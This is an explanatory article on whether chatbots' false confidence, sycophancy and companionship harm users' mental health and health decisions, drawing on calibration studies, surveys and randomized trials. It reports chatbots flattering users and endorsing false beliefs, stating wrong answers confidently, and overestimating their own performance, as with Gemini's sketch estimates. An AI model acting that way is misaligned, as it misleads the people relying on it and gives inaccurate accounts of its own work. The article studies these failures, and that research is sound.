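# Mental health and wellbeing harms from chatbots that present false confidence

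## What confident chatbots are, and what harm would mean

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text. People use them to look things up and to do schoolwork and office work. Fewer people use them to talk about their health, worries and relationships.

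Chatbots often state wrong answers in the same confident wording as right ones. They also tend to agree with their users, and some offer company as well as information. The evidence on whether any of this damages mental health is hard to interpret, because people who are already unhappy or isolated have more reason than others to turn to a chatbot.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict text (pretraining), then adjust it using examples and ratings of good answers (post-training).

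Nothing in that loop checks the finished sentence against the facts. Many chatbots can now search the web, which helps, but they still compose the reply the same way. Grammar and an assured tone recur in billions of sentences, so a model learns them well, while a little-known person's birthday may appear once or never. A reader who sees "She was born on 3 July" can't tell from the sentence whether the model gave that date a probability of 95% or 1%.

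A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues mathematically that pretraining would lead models to make false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. The proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The model's rate of false statements is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms that are usually small when a question has many possible wrong answers. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that the classifier could use to tell true statements from false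 ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape this result, but it would be useless. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger theorem by Xu and colleagues, that every language model must hallucinate on some possible inputs. It also describes contrasting work by Kadavath and colleagues, in which larger models carry fairly reliable signals of whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. So the model contains some information about its uncertainty, but it is unclear why so little of that information appears in its wording.

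### Why training favours firm and agreeable answers

Chatbots guess confidently partly because of how developers test them. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine worked this way. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a random date for someone's birthday.

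The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose three points on average by guessing. The argument establishes that the incentive to guess exists, but it does not measure how much of any one product's overconfidence comes from that incentive.

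Training on human preferences also pushes chatbots towards sounding confident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which they prefer, and developers tune the chatbot towards answers that score well. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the reward model learns this preference.

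Raters can also favour agreement. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the merits. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it more narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, and work out when tuning makes it more common. Light tuning does so when, and only when, the answers the model might already give that agree with the user's mistake earn a higher average reward than those that correct it. If the model would almost never agree before tuning, tuning changes little.

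Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds using questions in which a user states or presses a wrong view. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Stronger selection by reward increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, where the correcting answers scored higher. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might lean towards agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder, or because a rater may share the user's misconception.

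Post-training is probably not the only source. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from raw pretrained networks to released chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained network already shifted its answer towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But dropping an answer because the user objected was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained versions gave up answers they had rated as very probable about as often as less probable ones, so a firm first answer is a poor sign that a chatbot will stand by it. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the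 rates may not apply to those systems.

The problem has also appeared in commercial products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

### False confidence, sycophancy and companionship

Public discussion often runs these three features together, though each can occur without the others. The exchanges below are invented.

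A chatbot shows false confidence when it expresses more certainty than its answer's chance of being right warrants. For example, a woman taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the chatbot replies that the combination is completely safe for everyone. In fact, ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and strain the kidneys. False confidence can occur without flattery, as it does here, where the woman has offered no opinion for the chatbot to endorse.

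A chatbot can be sycophantic without showing much false confidence. For example, a man might write that two colleagues stopped talking when he walked in, and that this proves they are plotting to have him dismissed. The chatbot replies that it cannot be certain, but that his instincts sound right and he is wise to be on his guard. The reply hedges, but it still endorses a conclusion for which he has given almost no evidence.

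A companion chatbot is one that someone designs or uses as a friend, partner or confidant. It can fill that role without making errors or agreeing with the user. For example, a student types good night to a chatbot she has named Juno, and Juno replies that it loved hearing about her day and will be waiting for her tomorrow. Robb, presenting Common Sense Media's research on teenagers, gives two examples of chatbots designed as companions: Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, and Replika, which its makers market as a personal friend or partner. A general assistant such as ChatGPT also counts when a user treats it as a confidant.

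*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a model can be polite or admit doubt without accepting a false premise, and that a test that counts friendly wording as sycophancy will miss this difference. It recommends separately measuring agreement, correctness and calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

### From an answer to a harm

A false or flattering answer from a chatbot hurts a user only if the user comes to believe it or grows surer of it, acts on that belief, and ends up worse off as a result. Some users drop out at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives wrong answers to 1,000 users, half of them believe the answer, a fifth of those act on it, and one in twenty of those who act is harmed. Five people would be harmed, which a researcher could not tell from the number of wrong answers alone.

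Some harms need fewer steps. A delusion is a belief that can cause distress before anyone acts on it. A companion chatbot could affect wellbeing without changing any belief, by taking up evenings that the user would have spent with friends (social displacement) or by becoming the only way the user can calm down. Benefits can arise in the same ways. A correct answer can prompt someone to see a doctor in time, and a conversation can ease a bad night.

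"Worse off" also means worse off than the same person would have been without the chatbot, which depends on what they would have done instead. Asking a chatbot may leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have phoned a nurse, but better off if they would have asked nobody.

Researchers study six main outcomes. The usual measures differ a good deal in quality.

| Outcome | Usual measure | Main difficulty |
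|---|---|---|
| Distress | Symptom questionnaires, such as the PHQ-9 for depression (nine questions, scored 0 to 27) and the GAD-7 for anxiety (seven questions, 0 to 21) | A high score indicates symptoms; a diagnosis takes a clinician |
| Loneliness | The UCLA Loneliness Scale (20 questions, with shorter versions), or one survey question | Single questions are coarse |
| Emotional dependence | Questions about needing the chatbot to manage feelings and about distress without it, often adapted from scales for gaming or social media | No agreed score separates heavy use from harmful use |
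| Delusions | Clinical interviews and symptom ratings; outside clinics, questionnaires on unusual beliefs and how firmly people hold them | Few researchers know what the person believed beforehand |
| Self-harm | Structured questions about thoughts and attempts; hospital and death records | Serious events are rare, so studies need very many people |
| Harmful health decisions | Written medical cases, with clinicians scoring the action that each participant chooses | People may choose differently when they are really ill |

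National surveys rarely have room for full scales. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from an American group that campaigns on children and technology, asked young AI users how hard a month without AI would be. Twenty per cent of them, and 42% of daily users, said it would be very or somewhat hard. A child who relies on AI for homework could give that answer as easily as one who relies on it for comfort, so the question is a poor measure of emotional dependence.

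### How many people use chatbots, and how many for support

About half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Personal uses are much less common. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports from the same survey that 20% of all adults use chatbots for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice (roughly one in five chatbot users), and 4% for companionship. Among all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots, one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

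KFF (2026), a health research organisation, asked a different question and got a higher figure. In its poll, 16% of adults, and 28% of those aged 18 to 29, had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. Looking up the symptoms of depression would count here but might not count as emotional support in Pew's survey.

The best recent national figures for children come from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these, 67% had used a chatbot, including 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Among those who had used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of the whole sample.

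Other surveys of the young give anything from one in eight to two in three:

- Pew Research Center found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, in a survey from autumn 2025.
- A study in the journal *JAMA Pediatrics* put the share of 12- to 21-year-olds who sought mental health advice from chatbots in 2025 at 19.2%, or some 8.2 million people. Nearly two thirds of them had told nobody, as KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports.
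- Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.
- The Jed Foundation (JED), a mental health charity, questioned about 5,500 students. Nearly two thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, as NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports.

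The Jed Foundation's figure is the least safe to generalise, because it drew its students from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with it. Differences in question wording and respondents' ages explain much of the remaining variation between the figures. Asking a chatbot about a personal problem once is very different from treating it as a companion, and neither means that a person is in crisis, which needs to be estimated separately.

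### Why a link between use and distress can run either way

Several of these surveys found that heavier users feel worse. In Common Sense Media's sample, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, against 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used AI less often or never. This pattern could arise because AI use makes children lonelier or because lonelier children seek out AI more, and Common Sense Media names both possibilities. The survey also counted every kind of AI use, including reading the summaries in search results, so the pattern can't be tied specifically to conversations with chatbots.

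JED's research has the same limitation. Students who used AI when in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at JED, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether distressed students turn to AI. The suicidal thoughts may well have begun before the students first used a chatbot.

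Another possibility is confounding, in which a third factor causes both the chatbot use and the outcome. Lack of support at home could plausibly be such a factor. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* reports a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Those whose caregivers had not helped when asked, or who did not know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health.

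A hypothetical example shows how strong a false signal this can create. Of 100 teenagers without support at home, 60 confide in a chatbot. Of 100 with support, 20 do. Half of the unsupported group and a tenth of the supported group are distressed, whether or not they use a chatbot. Among the 80 users, 32 are distressed, or 40%. Among the 120 non-users, 28 are, or 23%. Users look far worse off, although the chatbot did not affect anyone's distress. The gap disappears when researchers compare users with non-users within each group, but they can do that only if they asked about support at home.

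Cause and effect can also run both ways. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest young people with worse mental health seek out AI, and using it may then make their difficulties worse. A single survey cannot separate these two effects. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which change came first, and randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not removes the confounding.

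## Measuring whether a chatbot sounds too certain and whether users rely on it

False confidence is easier to measure than most steps between a chatbot's answer and a harm, because measuring it requires no information about anyone's mental health. Researchers ask a chatbot questions with known answers, rate how certain each reply sounds, and compare the ratings with whether the replies are correct. Because not everyone believes a wrong answer, they then show replies to people and record who accepts them.

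### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it how sure it is, in words or as a percentage, or by estimating its certainty indirectly, for instance from the probabilities it gave to each token. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, draws this distinction. The two measures can disagree. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), several older models, including GPT-4, answered 2,487 American medical exam questions. Every model stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 whether its answer was right or wrong. The token probabilities were more informative because they passed 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Users don't see token probabilities, so the stated numbers and wording matter more for studying harm.

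Calibration error sums up the mismatch between confidence and accuracy in one figure. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, use the standard formula:

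calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 60 answers with a stated confidence of 95%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives another 40 with a stated confidence of 60%, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is (60/100) × 0.15, or 0.09.

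If a chatbot states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

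When the confidence lies in the wording, a simpler measure is the overconfidence rate:

overconfidence rate = P(wrong | strongly worded) = strongly worded wrong answers ÷ all strongly worded answers

The share of confident answers that are wrong is easy to confuse with the share of wrong answers that sound confident. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) shows that the two can differ widely, using confidence scores rather than wording. GPT-4o gave high confidence scores to 67 of its 71 wrong answers (94%). But it gave high scores to 232 of its 237 answers overall, so 67 of the 232 high-confidence answers (29%) were wrong. Someone deciding whether to believe a confident answer needs the second percentage.

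### Strong wording in five languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured both the wording and people's response to it. They gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each prompt included ten worked examples, five with phrases of certainty ("It's definitely D") and five with phrases of doubt ("I think it might be A"), so that the model would add such a phrase to its own answer.

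Three native or advanced speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7 for certainty. Ratings of 6 or 7 counted as strong, 3 to 5 as moderate and 1 or 2 as weak, and the majority decided each phrase's category. Rathi and colleagues trained a classifier on these ratings to grade the Llama answers.

Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o's error rate on these answers was lowest in English, at 11%, and highest in Mandarin, at 18%. It got about 19% of all the English questions wrong, so its strongly worded answers were somewhat more likely to be right than its average answer. For the Llama models, strong wording was almost no guide to accuracy. In German, the larger one got about 66% of all questions wrong, and 66% of its strongly worded answers were wrong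 too.

The models also followed each language's norms for expressing certainty. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its graded English answers, 53% of the German and 80% of the Mandarin, but weak wording in 59% of the Japanese. Whether this makes Japanese users safer depends on how they interpret the hedges.

### Whether people rely on the answer

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced almost no hedged wording in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "It is most likely". For each question, participants chose whether to use the AI's response or look the answer up later. They never saw the answer itself, so they could judge the reply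 only by its wording.

| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded replies that people relied on | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The Japanese hedges offered little protection. The same people relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones at every level of certainty, including the weakest. A developer who tested hedging only on English speakers would have missed this.

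Of every 1,000 English answers from GPT-4o that include some phrase of certainty or doubt, about 420 are strongly worded, and 11% of those, or about 46, are wrong. If people rely on 66% of strongly worded answers, they rely on about 30 of the 46 wrong ones, which is 3% of the 1,000. This estimate leaves out wrong answers with moderate or weak wording, some of which people would also accept.

The calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That held in the experiment, where nobody saw the answer, but in real use people can spot some errors. The calculation also leaves out most of what GPT-4o wrote. Rathi and colleagues kept only the replies that followed the format and included a phrase of certainty or doubt, which were just 29% of the English replies even though the model had ten examples to copy.

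That omission matters because people relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is Tarawa", even more than on emphatic ones. Rathi and colleagues don't explain why, but ordinary conversation suggests a reason. A person who says "The chemist closes at six" is already vouching for it, and adding "I'm confident" draws attention to their state of mind, and so to the possibility that they are mistaken. "It must close at six" is weaker still, because it suggests that the speaker is inferring the time rather than reporting something they know. GPT-4o's most common strong phrases included "I am confident that it is" and "It must be".

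Readers may also perceive certainty that a chatbot's wording doesn't express. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gave the same response.

An overconfidence rate that counts only emphatic phrases would miss a chatbot that never uses them, even if half its plain statements were false. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the confidence of the whole sentence from 0 to 100, using a small model trained on people's ratings. Their examples of high-confidence sentences are mostly plain statements of fact.

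### Changing the tone and nothing else

Confident answers are often better, so comparing people's reactions to naturally confident and hesitant replies is a poor way to measure the effect of tone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the markers of certainty while keeping the content the same. They showed each of 800 people one picture and a short description of a moral situation, with an AI's verdict and its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They randomly assigned its wording to be hedged ("perhaps", "seems"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

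After a single reading, 40.5% of people who saw confident wording reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. After adjusting for the type of flaw, confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. But it had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system.

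People who missed a flaw in the AI's reasoning agreed with its verdict and trusted it about as much as people who had read sound reasoning, while those who spotted a flaw reported less agreement and trust. This comparison is weaker than the one between tones because noticing a flaw was not randomly assigned. People who already agreed with the verdict may have had less reason to look for mistakes.

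*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a chatbot's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person.

Zheng and colleagues found that people can rely more on a chatbot without any change in how certain its answers sound. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a pair of earbuds, and a list of requirements. For half the people, the assistant began by asking two questions about their preferences. Each person received three replies, two of which broke one of the requirements. People who had answered the questions spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. The replies they received also fitted their preferences better, so the experiment can't separate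 the effect of being asked questions from the effect of tailored replies. Either could affect reliance when someone confides in a chatbot that asks how they are feeling.

### Asking chatbots to rate their own performance

A cautious user might ask a chatbot how well it did on a task. To test whether that works, Cash and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked them to estimate their number of correct answers. In two of the five studies, participants recognised rough sketches and answered trivia questions that were hard to look up. They made one estimate before the main round and another after it, without learning their scores in between.

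| Task and participant | Average number correct | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (out of 20): people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (out of 22): people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
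| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Trivia: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's summary of the research for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task. That matches the sketch results but not the trivia results, where both Claude models' estimates became more accurate and people's did not. Claude Sonnet underestimated its own performance. In another of the studies, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would predict 67.1% of American football results correctly and was right about 66.4% of them.

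Overconfidence was common in these studies but varied with the model and the task, so a chatbot's assessment of its own work is unreliable, whether favorable or not. Cash told Bittel that users should still ask a chatbot how confident it is, because an admission of low confidence is a good sign that they shouldn't trust the answer. Oppenheimer added that people learn from birth to read cues such as a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and chatbots offer few of them.

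### What has improved in newer models

Cash and colleagues collected their data between late 2023 and March 2025, and Rathi and colleagues used models from 2024. Chatbots have since become much more accurate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They chose questions that at least one of a panel of models available earlier in 2026 got wrong. Even so, the five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try.

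Better accuracy lowers the overconfidence rate even if the chatbot's wording stays the same. A chatbot that states everything firmly and is wrong 3% of the time has an overconfidence rate of 3%. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch, because a user who has seen dozens of correct answers has less reason to check the next one.

Models have more room to improve on consistency. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on each of four tries. The five best models averaged 85.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. The test is strict, since a model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 answers right only 85% of the time. But the results do show that two people can ask practically the same question and get different answers, one correct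 and one wrong.

The wrong answers seldom expressed doubt. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge read one wrong answer for each question that a model had failed. The judge found some doubt or an alternative answer in 39% of cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second AI judge put the figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. These figures don't measure calibration, because nobody graded the correct answers for hedging and Anthropic's models might hedge just as often when they are right.

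Other 2026 studies did measure calibration, using models' numerical confidence ratings, with uneven results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave its confidence as about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when its evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a model that always said 50% would score 0.25. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, so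 people using the cheapest version of a chatbot may get the least reliable answers and confidence estimates.

The largest gap appeared in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 10%. Part of that gap could come from the selection, because picking the problems with the highest estimates tends to favor those where the estimate is too high. The result shows that a very capable model can misjudge what it can do, although few people ask a chatbot to settle conjectures in geometry.

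None of these four studies tested whether people rely on the answers. The estimate of 30 mistaken acceptances per 1,000 answers is for GPT-4o, and this section has no comparable figure for the chatbots people use now.

### Where the measurements can mislead

Nearly all this research uses questions with an answer key, and many of the questions that matter for mental health don't have one. If a woman asks whether her husband still loves her, researchers can grade how certain the reply sounds but can't mark it right or wrong. Some personal questions have parts that researchers can check, such as whether two medicines are safe together. A trial of medical advice at Oxford used written cases where doctors had agreed on the right course of action.

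People may also rely on chatbots differently when the question is about their own lives. Rathi and colleagues chose obscure geography so that participants would know little about the subject. A woman asking about her marriage knows far more about it than the chatbot does, which could make her harder to mislead, but she may also be hoping for a particular answer, which could have the opposite effect. We can't tell from trivia experiments which effect is stronger.

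The prompt can change the result as much as the model does. Tao and colleagues asked models short factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The instruction cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20 but left GPT-5's at 0.47, which reversed which model looked better calibrated. Most users never ask a chatbot to hedge, so the results without the instruction are the better guide to what they see. The share of strong wording that Rathi and colleagues found is also a weaker guide to ordinary use, because half the examples in their prompts expressed certainty and half expressed doubt.

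People can also disagree about how certain a phrase sounds. In Rathi and colleagues' study, the people who rated GPT-4o's phrases agreed only moderately in English and less in Mandarin. Tao and colleagues note that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%.

Researchers need to compare how often people accept right and wrong answers. A user who accepts 66% of wrong answers can distinguish right from wrong to some extent if they accept 95% of right answers, but not if they accept 66% of those too. Participants who see only the opening words of a reply cannot make this distinction. The same comparison matters when a company adds uncertainty wording as a safeguard, because a chatbot that hedged everything could discourage people from accepting its correct answers as well as its mistakes.

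## Testing whether chatbot advice leaves people better or worse off

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's advice leaves people better or worse off by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else, then comparing how the groups fare. This method includes what users tell the chatbot, what they take from its reply and what they do next. A chatbot's test score can't show how its advice affects people, because the test omits all three.

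### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical cases, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They revised each case until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case.

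Participants read one or two cases, written as though they were the patient, then chose a course of action and named the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

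The researchers also gave the models the full text of each case and asked them the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant using the model named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

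People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. Across the trial, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was. Chatbot users were worse at naming relevant conditions, and the odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. If a third of chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have.

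### Where the information went missing

Some of the loss occurred because participants gave the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out details needed for a good answer. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. A doctor would normally ask about these details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

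The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants put one in their final answer, so at least half of the correct suggestions went unused. The models typically named two or three possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants did only slightly better when choosing among them, as 39% of the conditions in their final answers were correct. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

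The models also made mistakes. Two participants used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed these problems. The models usually passed a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% while participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the human rate, and they did poorly on different cases than people did.

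### What the trial shows about harm

Rebecca Payne, a GP who worked on the trial, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". The haemorrhage conversation supports her warning, because someone who followed that advice could die. But people using search engines also made dangerous choices, and the trial found that chatbot users did no better or worse on average at the most important decision, whether to get help and how urgently. Someone who would otherwise have looked nothing up might still gain from asking a chatbot.

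The trial's participants worked from written cases and were not ill themselves. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read the reply carefully.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Higher scores on medical questions alone would probably make little difference, since the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full case. Newer models would help more if they asked better questions and put the most important advice first. Some may well do so, but only a test with users can show it.

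Much of the newer research tests only the models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most evaluations start too late, after someone has turned a patient's complaint into a tidy case. It tests models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at the earlier stage, with and without a short instruction about helping the person reach care. This comparison could show whether the instruction improves the first reply, but not whether a worried person would act on that reply.

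### Following personal advice

Most personal advice can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers have to look at what happens to the people who receive it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Most of the 2,302 participants, all in the UK, spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

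By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it. The researchers had given the chatbot the personal details and questionnaire answers of randomly chosen participants, which raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. All these figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

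The advice made no lasting difference to wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single score, on a scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about it. Two to three weeks later they scored 0.02 lower (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction.

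People who followed the personal advice felt better than those who didn't. But the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, so the content of the personal advice is unlikely to be the reason. People who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The researchers also counted the people who got much worse, since an average can hide them. In each group, about 6 to 8% of participants either got clearly worse scores on two short questionnaires or moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety. The rates were similar whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby. Some people will get worse in the weeks after any conversation, so it is hard to tell from timing alone whether a conversation harmed a particular person.

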